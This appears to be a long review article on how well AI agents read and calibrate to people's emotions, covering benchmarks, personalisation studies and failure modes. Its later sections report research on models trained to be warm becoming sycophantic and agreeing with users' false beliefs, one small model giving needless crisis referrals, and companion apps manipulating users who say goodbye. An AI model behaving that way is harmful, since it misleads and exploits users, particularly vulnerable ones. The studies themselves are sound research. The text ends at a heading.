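*How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, the project page for the AttuneBench benchmark, describes a test closer to how people use chatbots. Twelve people held 200 conversations with AI models about subjects such as relationships, health and money, and recorded their own emotions at each turn. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, then tried to predict those emotions. Nine of them had F1 scores between 0.133 and 0.141, and even the best models missed more emotions than they identified.

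These scores are not comparable with those for the social media posts because the tasks and labels differ. The page also gives no score for human observers, who might have done just as badly, since a line about a boyfriend or a job can fit several moods. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that language models still have difficulty predicting the emotions people say they feel.

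Language models can outscore people on standard tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. But these tests have fixed answers, so a model can do well by knowing how people usually react. A particular user may react differently, and only that user can say how they feel.

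Tests of affective empathy are even harder to interpret. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large models scored higher than people, including psychology students, on cognitive empathy but well below them on affective empathy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that researchers designed these kinds of tests for humans and adapted them only superficially for models. As with the anxiety questionnaires, a model may only be giving the most likely answer.

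When people explain their feelings in words, language models can judge those feelings at least as well as strangers can, but both are often far from the person's own account. El-Tawil and colleagues found less encouraging results for speech when they compared voice models with speakers' own ratings.

### People who are harder to read

In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, labellers who shared an author's age group, gender and race were slightly but significantly better at judging what the author felt than other labellers. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. The human labellers may have benefited from knowing how people like them write, which a one-line description doesn't provide.

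Culture can affect calibration without affecting tracking. In the study of reactions to 2,185 videos, facial expressions had largely the same meaning across cultures, but many were subtler in Japan. If a model learned from North American faces, its readings of someone who shows half as much emotion could have a correlation of 1 with what that person feels, but a slope of 0.5. A researcher who reported only the correlation would conclude that the model worked equally well in both places.

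The AttuneBench models read emotions less accurately in participants who reported diagnoses of anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD. According to the project page, this gap comes from the complex ways these participants express emotion, not from the topics they discussed. With only 12 participants, though, one or two unusual people could produce this gap. It deserves a larger study because people with anxiety or depression are among the most likely to talk to a chatbot about their troubles.

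Hidden emotions are the hardest to study, partly because of how researchers choose their material. Ong and colleagues kept only clips in which the storyteller's face was always visible and the story was emotional, and they excluded sensitive subjects such as mental health and suicide. These rules are sensible for a public dataset, but they leave out many of the people who most need an accurate listener. Scores on such clips probably overestimate how well a system would read someone who is trying to hide distress.

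Readers can also see more emotion than the writer felt. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, many of the posts that other people misread used emotional language, but the people who wrote them had labelled them neutral. A person can write "I'm devastated" about a cancelled television series. An agent that took every strong word literally would have a slope well above 1 for people who exaggerate.

### Sounding empathic

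An agent can seem empathic without reading anyone accurately, and many studies measure only how empathic it seems. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with professionals on messages from real patients or other health-care users. In 13 of the studies, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the professionals. The two exceptions concerned dermatology.

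The reviewers could combine figures from thirteen of the studies, all on versions of ChatGPT. The chatbot replies were rated higher on average, with a standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the spread of the ratings) of 0.87, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random chatbot reply would be rated higher than a random human one about 73% of the time. The results differed greatly between studies, so the average is only a rough guide to any one clinic or chatbot.

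None of the raters was the person who had asked for help. Some were clinicians or students, and others stood in for patients. Fourteen of the 15 studies also used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. In the best-known study, by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided", and counted 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathic, against 4.6% of physicians' replies. Raters in another study judged how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, but being friendly doesn't require knowing what the patient feels.

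Length may also have helped the chatbots. According to an earlier review cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic, whatever they contain. A busy doctor who answers in two sentences could be rated less empathetic than a chatbot that writes four paragraphs, even if the doctor understood the problem better.

Later studies mostly agree that the text itself impresses people. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review from July 2026, found that models' replies were generally at least as empathetic as physicians' in eight studies, with no significant difference in one. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* took some of its human replies from the writers a panel had ranked as most compassionate, and raters still preferred the AI's. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg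 (2026) found that people rated relationship advice from a language model higher for cognitive empathy (understanding) than advice from humans. Their participants were rating texts, so the result doesn't show which writer had understood the situation better.

The same problem affects ratings of people. Kumar and colleagues found that participants felt empathy but failed to express it, and that personalised coaching by a language model substantially improved how they expressed it. Expressing empathy therefore seems to be a skill that people can learn separately from feeling it. People's opinions of their own empathy don't reliably show how accurate they are either. *Not As Good as You Think?* found that people who tend to feel more positive emotion described themselves as more empathic but performed worse on tests of empathy.

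### What recipients want

People also rate a reply differently depending on who they think wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People found replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a human had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants gave lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped a human writer. Since a label cannot make a reply more accurate, these ratings must partly measure something other than accuracy.

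Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between human and AI empathy. According to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, the 691 participants across four studies rated ChatGPT's responses as more empathetic than human ones, yet chose the human source 57 to 62% of the time. People clearly preferred the human source, but about four choices in ten went to the AI.

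In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger and Cameron discuss one possible reason. Offering empathy takes people effort, which signals that the other person matters to them. Yet participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's responses, perhaps because they judged the text as if a person had written it. Trained crisis responders also usually received lower ratings than the AI, but they too were strangers to the participants. Cameron suggests that people may accept clumsier empathy from a close friend.

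For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations between 109 office workers and language models. The workers themselves rated the empathy of each reply. They also rated seven aspects of the AI's behaviour, including whether it understood their feelings, understood their point of view, and remembered what they had said.

The workers' judgments varied greatly from person to person. Those who tend to manage their emotions by rethinking a situation wanted less empathy when they discussed personal or work problems. Workers particularly valued being understood and getting replies tailored to them. A single poor reply substantially lowered the rating of the whole conversation, so an agent that is right on average may still fail if its occasional mistakes are bad enough.

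Suh and colleagues then tested whether a language model could predict these ratings from the conversations. The model picked the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time, and its rank correlation with the workers' ratings was 0.369. The workers often explained their ratings by expectations that did not appear in the conversation, which limits how accurately any outside judge can predict them. Some training methods use the moods of simulated users as rewards, and these simulated users have the same limitation when they stand in for real ones.

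A user's rating of how well an agent understands them does not measure the agent's accuracy. Someone may feel understood after a vague but warm reply, as people do with horoscopes, or feel misunderstood when an agent correctly points out that they seem angry. Researchers would need to ask users separately how they feel and whether the agent seems to understand. They could then compare the agent's reading with the users' reported feelings before looking at whether users felt understood.

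### Following one person for weeks

Researchers have mostly tested whether a system can read the emotion someone expresses in a few minutes of speech, a short conversation or a few lines of text. They have hardly tested whether an agent's own state tracks one person's emotions over weeks. The clips in the Stanford dataset last about two minutes, and the SENSE-7 conversations are independent of one another. Most of the robots and simulated agents with their own emotional state never met the same person day after day. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear sign of a lasting mood in the language model they studied.

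In a longer test, researchers could ask people to report their mood several times a day while they use an agent, and record both the agent's reading of that mood and its own state each time. They would first have to decide how the agent's state should respond to the user's mood. If the agent is supposed to steady its user, as a good nurse does, the correlation between its arousal and the user's may need to be negative.

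Researchers would also need two comparisons to show that an agent tracks its user's feelings. The first is with a program that always predicts the user's usual mood. If someone averages 6 on a ten-point scale and rarely goes below 5 or above 7, that program will seldom be far wrong, even though it doesn't track changes in mood. The second is with another person's mood reports. Many people feel better at weekends and worse late at night, so an agent whose state depended only on the day and time could appear to follow its user. If the agent's state fits a stranger's reports just as well, it hasn't learned to follow this particular user.

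## How can an agent adjust its responses to the person in front of it?

An agent that talks to the same person repeatedly can learn where it misreads them and correct for how they show emotion. When a cue is ambiguous, it can react less or ask about it. It can also control how much its reading of the person affects its own emotional state and the emotion it displays.

### Learning one person's scale

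The simplest correction is a personal baseline. If someone's voice is always flat, the agent records how it usually sounds and responds only to changes from that. But a baseline corrects only a constant error, so the agent may still misjudge how large a change is.

Take again the agent that read a person's happiness of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 as 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. Its reading, *y*, depends on the person's report, *x*:

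*y* = 0.5*x* + 3.5

Rearranging this gives *x* = 2*y* − 7, which restores the person's own scale. A reading of 5.5, for example, becomes 4.

A few self-reports are enough to find the correction. Suppose the person reports 3 when the agent reads 5, and 7 when it reads 7. The agent's reading rose by 2 while the report rose by 4, so the slope is 0.5. If the person had given only one report, on a day when they felt 7, the agent's reading would also have been 7 and would wrongly have seemed to need no correction. Reports are most useful when they come from very different moods.

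Real readings also contain random errors, and this correction doubles them. If the slope were 0.1, it would multiply them by ten. It is therefore safer to correct only as far as the correlation, *r*, justifies:

estimate = *X* + *r* × (*sₓ* / *sᵧ*) × (*y* − *Y*)

*X* and *Y* are the averages of the person's reports and the agent's readings, and *sₓ* and *sᵧ* are their standard deviations. In the example, the averages are 5 and 6, and the reports vary twice as much as the readings. With *r* = 1, the formula gives 2*y* − 7 again. With *r* = 0.5, it gives *y* − 1, a more cautious estimate.

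When *r* = 0, the estimate is 5 whatever the agent sees. If a person's display is unrelated to what they feel, no correction can recover the feeling, so the agent can only guess their usual mood or look for other evidence. Arousal in speech may be close to this case, since El-Tawil and colleagues found that models trained on observers' labels could not predict it.

### How much personal data helps

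*An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026) describes EmoGaze, which infers emotion from the tiny movements eyes make while looking at one spot. EmoGaze starts with a classifier trained on other people, then retrains it when a new user labels some of their own emotions, giving those examples extra weight. Using 1% of the user's data improved performance by 2.3%, and the gains levelled off beyond 10%. The paper estimates that a user can provide enough labels in less than a minute. The user would still have to spread the labels over days to cover many different moods.

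An agent can also use facts about a person instead of examples. In *Modelling Emotions in Face-to-Face Setting* (2025), a model used eye-tracking to predict how people reacted to short clips of actors speaking. Adding the viewers' personality traits raised the F1 score for predicting the arousal they felt from 0.36 to 0.52. The gain is large, but the clips were acted and the viewers were a fairly uniform group.

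A personalised system may adapt to someone judging an emotion rather than to the person feeling it. *Meta-PerSER* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns from a few examples how a particular listener judges emotion in speech. The system predicted such judgments significantly better than standard methods, but the listener may be wrong about what the speaker feels.

Labels from the person are often unavailable, as *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) points out. Some methods therefore adapt to a new face using unlabelled images. This can help with unusual facial features, but the images alone can't show whether this person smiles when happy or when embarrassed.

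### Two weeks with PAIR

Language models can use examples from a particular person without retraining if the examples are included in their input. *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) proposes this for recognizing emotion in speech. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in a companion that 19 people talked to for 14 days.

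1. Before the first day, each person answered questions about their life and habits. They also described a recent emotional event and rated its valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt) from 1 to 9.
2. In each session, the person described something that had happened and rated how they felt. PAIR estimated the same three numbers without seeing the ratings, and the person didn't see the estimates.
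3. PAIR then held a short supportive conversation, after which the person rated their feelings again. People who did not feel well understood could correct it.
4. After each evening session, a language model summarised recent events, corrections and errors in at most 150 words. PAIR used this summary in later estimates.

The table compares PAIR's first estimates with people's own ratings over 1,093 sessions.

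| Dimension | Correlation | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Dominance | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.65 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line correction could account for, so one correction for everybody would account for about 46% of the variation in valence but only 6% in arousal. PAIR worked from text, even when people spoke, so it lacked the tone of voice that might have revealed their arousal.

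The results for valence are good for everyday conversations, but they don't show how much the personal information contributed, because the researchers did not test PAIR without it. The error in valence did not fall significantly over the two weeks. PAIR's unreliable memory may be one reason. Six people said it had taken their feedback into account, while nine said that their corrections did not last or that they had stopped correcting it. PAIR also treated an event from three days earlier as current and one person's occasional activities as habits.

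Some people adjusted to PAIR instead. One thought it took her emotions as "way too extreme" and softened her wording to compensate. Another learned to state their emotions explicitly. Such changes can make an agent look better calibrated when it is the user who has adapted. If someone starts to understate their feelings, a correction the agent has already learned may also no longer fit them.

### Combining expectations with a new cue

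However well an agent knows someone, a single cue may be ambiguous. The agent should then combine the cue with what it already expected. If both are uncertain in the usual bell-shaped way, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (*m* / *u* + *c* / *v*) / (1 / *u* + 1 / *v*)

Here *m* is the mood the agent expected, *c* is the mood the cue suggests, and *u* and *v* are their variances, which measure how uncertain each is. Suppose the agent expects a mood of 5 and hears a voice that suggests 2. If the two are equally uncertain, the estimate is 3.5. If the cue's variance is three times as large, the estimate is 4.25, so the agent should react less.

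Averaging the possible moods behind a remark can also mislead an agent. A flat "I'm fine" might come from a contented person whose mood rates a 7 or an unhappy one whose mood rates a 2. The average is 4.5, but the person is probably not in a middling mood, and a reply that suits a middling mood may suit neither case. Asking how the person feels is more useful here than replying to the average.

Whether an agent should ask what a user wants depends on how much the question bothers the user and how reliable the answer is. In the earlier illustration of mood rewards, a fitting reply raised a user's mood by 8 points, an unfitting one lowered it by 6, and a vague but warm one raised it by 4. Suppose asking first lowers mood by 1 point because it interrupts. If the answer always reveals what the user wants, asking yields 8 − 1 = 7 points. That is better than a vague but warm reply, and better than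 acting on a guess unless the agent is more than 93% sure. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, asking yields an average of 4.2 points, barely more than the vague but warm reply. People who say "I'm fine" when they aren't may well repeat it when asked, which would make their answers less reliable.

Fourteen of the 19 people who used PAIR valued its clarifying and follow-up questions. One described reaching a good understanding after "going back and forth three, four times", but another found the questions missed the point. To ask a question, an agent also needs some idea of what might be wrong.

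### BayesAct

*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) presents BayesAct, a system that considers several possibilities at once and takes all of them into account when it acts. It is based on affect control theory, a sociological theory about how people see one another. According to the theory, people in a culture largely agree on how good, powerful and active a typical professor or student is. Each quality is rated from −4.3 to 4.3. A professor is rated (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) and a student (1.8, 0.7, 1.2), so the two seem about equally good, but the professor seems more powerful and less active.

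Events change these impressions. A professor who yells at a student seems less nice than professors in general. The theory measures the mismatch as deflection:

*D* = Σ (*f* − *t*)²

*f* is the usual view of someone or something, *t* is the impression after the event, and Σ means adding up the squared differences over all the scales. For example, if yelling lowered a professor's niceness from 1.7 to −0.3, that scale would add 4 to the deflection. The theory's central claim is that people act to keep deflection low, so a professor is more likely to advise a student than to yell at one.

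BayesAct turns this into a method for learning who it is dealing with.

1. It starts with several hundred guesses about how good, powerful and active the person is.
2. For each guess, it predicts what such a person would do next to keep deflection low.
3. It observes what the person does and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it best.
4. It draws a new set of guesses according to these weights, and adds a little random variation so that it doesn't get stuck on a wrong one.
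5. It chooses what to do and how to do it, weighing the goal of the task against the deflection it expects. A tutor, for example, can set the same exercise as a command or as a suggestion.

Suppose BayesAct assigns equal probability to a person seeing themselves as a boss or as a patient, and the person gives an order. If a boss would do so 60% of the time and a patient 20%, the probability of "boss" rises from 50% to 75%. BayesAct keeps a similar set of probabilities for its own identity.

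In simulations, two BayesAct agents that knew only their own identities usually learned each other's within about 15 turns. They could still do this with enough noise to turn "apprehend" into "confide in", but not with extreme noise. When one agent's identity changed during the conversation, the other updated its estimate, in one example with a delay of about 30 turns. These agents had an easier task than an agent that deals with people, because their partners behaved exactly as the theory predicts.

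Hoey and colleagues also tested BayesAct with 20 people practising for an exam. Ten used a tutor that chose its emotional remarks with BayesAct, and ten used one that chose them at random. The BayesAct group agreed more strongly that the tutor acted as if it understood their mood, and found its responses less awkward. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed using their tutor. The comparison was weak because the random tutor could choose remarks such as "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this". It would have been fairer to compare BayesAct with a tutor that was always polite.

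The researchers compared BayesAct with prompts in one unchanging tone, using a simulation of a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. The fixed-tone prompts worked as well as BayesAct's for someone who saw themselves as a patient, but much worse for someone who identified as an elder or a boss. However, the simulation assumed that prompts that clash with a person's identity can confuse them, so the result follows partly from that assumption.

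Researchers have since used BayesAct to model human behaviour as well as to design assistants. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) applied it to people's choices about whether to cooperate. Hoey (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, revised it so that the balance between keeping deflection low and reasoning about consequences depends on how uncertain the situation is. A key part of the revised model could explain human biases about fairness and conformity.

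BayesAct adapts to who a person is, but it still interprets their behaviour using average ratings from their culture. It would misjudge someone who insults friends affectionately unless it also learned what that person means by insults.

### Limiting the agent's own reaction

Once an agent has accurately read a person's emotion, it must decide how strongly to respond. *Modeling Empathy* (Yalçın and DiPaola, 2019) divides computational empathy into three components: recognising and expressing emotion, regulating it, and reasoning about the other person's situation. Regulation covers how the empathiser's mood, personality and closeness to the other person affect its response. The review draws on a theory by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which empathy begins with automatically catching another's emotion. An animal or person has to hold back that reaction before it can console anyone.

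The simplest way for an agent to regulate its response is to multiply its reading of the person's emotion by a number below 1 and use the result as its own state. Suppose a person's distress is 8 out of 10 and the multiplier is 0.25. The agent reads 8, but its own distress rises only to 2. It can then show concern without alarm and still call for help, because its reading is still 8. If it reduced the reading itself to 2, it would seriously underestimate the person's distress and might do nothing.

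Many designers have fixed these settings in advance. Yalçın and DiPaola describe EMMA, a model by Boukricha and colleagues that adjusts empathy for mood, liking and familiarity. Only the mood seems to change during an interaction. Another model uses predetermined personalities and social ties. Such an agent regulates its responses, but in the same way for everyone it likes equally.

Churamani, Barros and colleagues (2020), in *Affect-Driven Modelling of Robot Personality for Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions*, tested how the strength of a robot's reactions affects its behaviour. They gave the robot NICO an "affective core" that determines how patient it is and how intensely it experiences an interaction. NICO then played 31 people at the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and neither gets anything if the other refuses. NICO learned what to offer from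 its own mood, which depended partly on people's faces and voices. People ranked the patient, emotionally reactive version higher on persistence, and the impatient, unreactive version higher on generosity and altruism. So people do not necessarily see a more reactive robot as kinder.

The right amount of reaction also varies between occasions and between people, as it did among the SENSE-7 office workers. PAIR's users sometimes wanted reassurance and sometimes practical advice, and one said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you". An agent could learn such preferences from how a person responds, but if it checked only their immediate mood, it might learn to flatter them.

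### Do people benefit, and at what cost?

People generally felt better after their conversations with PAIR. Their valence rose by about half a point on average, and by 1.34 points in sessions that began with a rating of 4 or lower. They also rated the conversations as slightly more helpful in the second week. However, the study had no control group, and very low moods tend to improve without help. Writing about a problem may also have helped, whatever PAIR replied.

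Even if PAIR caused the improvement, accurate calibration may not have been the reason. People's ratings of how well it understood them were almost unrelated to the size of its errors. Among the 12 people who corrected PAIR in some sessions but not others, average valence fell by 0.27 points in sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 in the rest. Being misunderstood may have made them feel worse, or a bad day may have made them both unhappier and harder to please. Many of the corrections concerned facts, memory or unsuitable advice, which a better estimate of valence would not have fixed.

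Trials with control groups offer some indirect support. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the PAIR study, cites an analysis of 32 randomised trials in which AI support reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Systems with personalisation had larger effects, although they may also have been better in other ways. Other evaluations measure only how people perceive an agent, not whether it helps them. *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) compared an empathetic digital human with a neutral one and found significant differences in how empathic people thought the two agents were.

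Adjustment also takes effort from the user. Quan and colleagues kept PAIR's conversations short because people in diary studies give poorer data when reporting feels like work. PAIR's users wrote about 3% less each day. Some had learned to be concise, but one shared less because the advice had become repetitive. An agent that asks too often could lose the information it needs to calibrate its responses.

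The most useful information about a person can also be the most private. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) points out that some methods rely on questionnaires or a clinical diagnosis, and that using demographic groups as a substitute may introduce bias. Three of PAIR's users told it things they would have hesitated to tell other people. Quan and colleagues recommend storing as little as possible and letting people inspect, correct and delete what the system remembers. However, deleting a painful memory may also delete the example from which the agent learned how this person sounds when upset.

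Finally, Yalçın and DiPaola warn that self-reports may mislead a system that uses them to recognise emotion. If a person always says they are two points happier than they are, the agent will learn to add two points to its readings. It would still appear perfectly calibrated when checked against more of that person's reports. To detect the error, it would need evidence that the person controls less directly, such as how they sleep or whether they still see their friends, and collecting that would intrude even more on their privacy.

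## What happens when learned emotional responses are miscalibrated?

An agent that misjudges someone's mood often does no harm, because a polite reply suits most moods. The failures that matter come in four kinds.

- It misses distress. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite an earlier study in which a small percentage of users told companion chatbots about a mental health crisis. The chatbots often gave inadequate or even harmful replies.
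- It reacts too strongly. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added emotional remarks to medical questions, one small model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.
- It matches an emotion that it should steady, like a nurse who panics along with the patient.
- It reads someone well and uses the reading against them, for instance by playing on a lonely person's reluctance to leave.

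Better calibration would reduce the first two failures, but it could make the last one worse. The models that learned to manipulate only susceptible users had to identify those users first. The problem was their goal, and identifying users more accurately could help them achieve it.

Missing distress and overreacting also trade off. Suppose a designer considers a missed crisis 20 times as bad as a needless alarm. The agent should then act whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, and it will alarm many people who are fine. That may be reasonable, but it depends on the agent's probability estimates being accurate. If the agent estimates 2% when the probability is really 10%, it will stay silent when the designer wanted it to act.

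### How mirroring can amplify a mood

A simple rule shows how matching someone's tone can make a bad mood worse. The numbers are invented for illustration, and real moods are less regular. Let 0 be a person's normal mood, with negative numbers for low moods, and suppose that each turn of a conversation changes it as follows:

next mood = 0.8 × mood + 0.3 × agent's tone

If the agent's tone is *k* times the person's mood, this becomes

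next mood = (0.8 + 0.3*k*) × mood

The table shows what happens to someone who starts at −3.

| Agent's tone | Change per turn | Mood after ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (*k* = 0) | Fades by 20% | −0.3 |
| Half as low as the person's mood (*k* = 0.5) | Fades by 5% | −1.8 |
| As low as the person's mood (*k* = 1) | Deepens by 10% | −7.8 |

The mood deepens whenever *k* is above two thirds. An agent with *k* = 0.5 is below that threshold, but if it reads every mood as 1.5 times as strong as it is, its tone is 0.75 times the person's mood, which then deepens by 2.5% a turn. If someone's moods fade more slowly, so that the 0.8 is 0.9, an agent with *k* = 0.5 deepens them by 5% a turn even when it reads them perfectly. The same agent could therefore calm one user and make another's mood worse.

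The rule also applies to high spirits, so a mirroring agent could feed someone's excitement about a reckless plan. But the rule doesn't account for whether the person feels understood. Following it literally would mean answering grief with cheerfulness, which most grieving people would find unbearable.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. It concludes that the companions intensified users' existing emotional states, with good results for some and bad results for others. However, interviews can't show that this happened because the companions mirrored users' emotions.

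Beliefs could spiral in the same way as moods. If a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees, the user may return more convinced of it. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) lists "echo-chamber mental health crises" among the risks of companion chatbots, but it is a commentary and does not measure how often they happen. The closest controlled studies covered ordinary false beliefs and included no delusional users.

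### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model friendlier changes what it tells people. They used GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people, making the tone warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five language models, ranging in size from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

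The researchers tested each model before and after this training with questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In their example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

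| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 for plain questions. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap.

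The effect of sadness is the most troubling result. The warm models' answers got worse when people expressed sadness, so the models evidently detected it but responded to it badly. A sad person may well want a gentler correction, but the answer should still be right.

Some of the errors are subtle. The Oxford Internet Institute's research summary *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but one trained to be warm might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

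Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not by itself make the models much worse.

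Why warmth has this effect is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from human writing learns the two habits together. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives some support for this. Inside the model, the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlapped. Steering the model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers had mathematically separated the two directions.

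### A challenge to the warmth result

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the training data could explain much of the damage. For their main control, which was simpler than the cold rewriting, they trained models on the original ChatGPT replies. They compared these with models trained on warm versions of the replies. They used 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, and small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The table averages the three models' scores.

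| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Quality of emotional support | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Training on ordinary replies did as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues think this happened because the training conversations were unlike the tests, which consist mostly of single factual questions. Warmth did make the models better at emotional support.

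Model size may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which seem to lose knowledge more easily when retrained, as Llama-8b did in the earlier study. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models. The newer study therefore gives good reason to doubt that warmth caused the losses in small models, but it doesn't explain why larger models got worse after training on warm replies but not on cold ones. Training the larger models on the unaltered replies would be a better test.

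Shi and colleagues' second experiment also counts against uniform warmth. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and wrote two versions of the replies. One version was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and warm only for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the average honesty score was 50% before training, 35% after training with uniform warmth and 52% after training with the varied tone. Uniform warmth did worse than the varied tone in all three models.

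The test could hardly have shown that warmth increases sycophancy, because all three models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time before any training. The varied tone helped Llama most, but Llama still gave that answer in about 90% of cases.

One experiment added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after 1,664 questions. Across six models (Llama and DeepSeek, each with and without the two kinds of training), the remarks made every model more honest, by 5 to 24 points, but reduced accuracy on medical reasoning in five of the six. The untrained Llama, which sometimes offered crisis support instead of an answer, dropped from 43% to 29%. Happy remarks usually reduced accuracy the least, but in all six models they produced the fewest safe responses to harmful requests, or tied for the fewest.

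### Companions that resist goodbyes

Unlike with the warm models, there may be an incentive for companion apps to mislead users, because many of these apps earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues studied how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. Users did so in 11 to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in long conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times for each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's last reply was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, they judged 37.4% of these replies to be manipulative.

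| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that manipulation is avoidable. The audit doesn't show that anyone at the other companies wrote these replies on purpose. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might beg a user to stay without being instructed to, and a reward for longer conversations would reinforce that behaviour. The model would need almost no insight into the user, since it only has to recognise a goodbye.

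De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
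| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.6 | 63 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 |

The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed, and guilt had no measurable effect. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, probably because they were telling Jessie off. About three quarters of those who sent another message said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One person replied "You have been more than enough" to repeated pleas.

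The paid participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year would react. The tactics may also backfire, since in a later experiment they made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others.

### Grief when a companion changes

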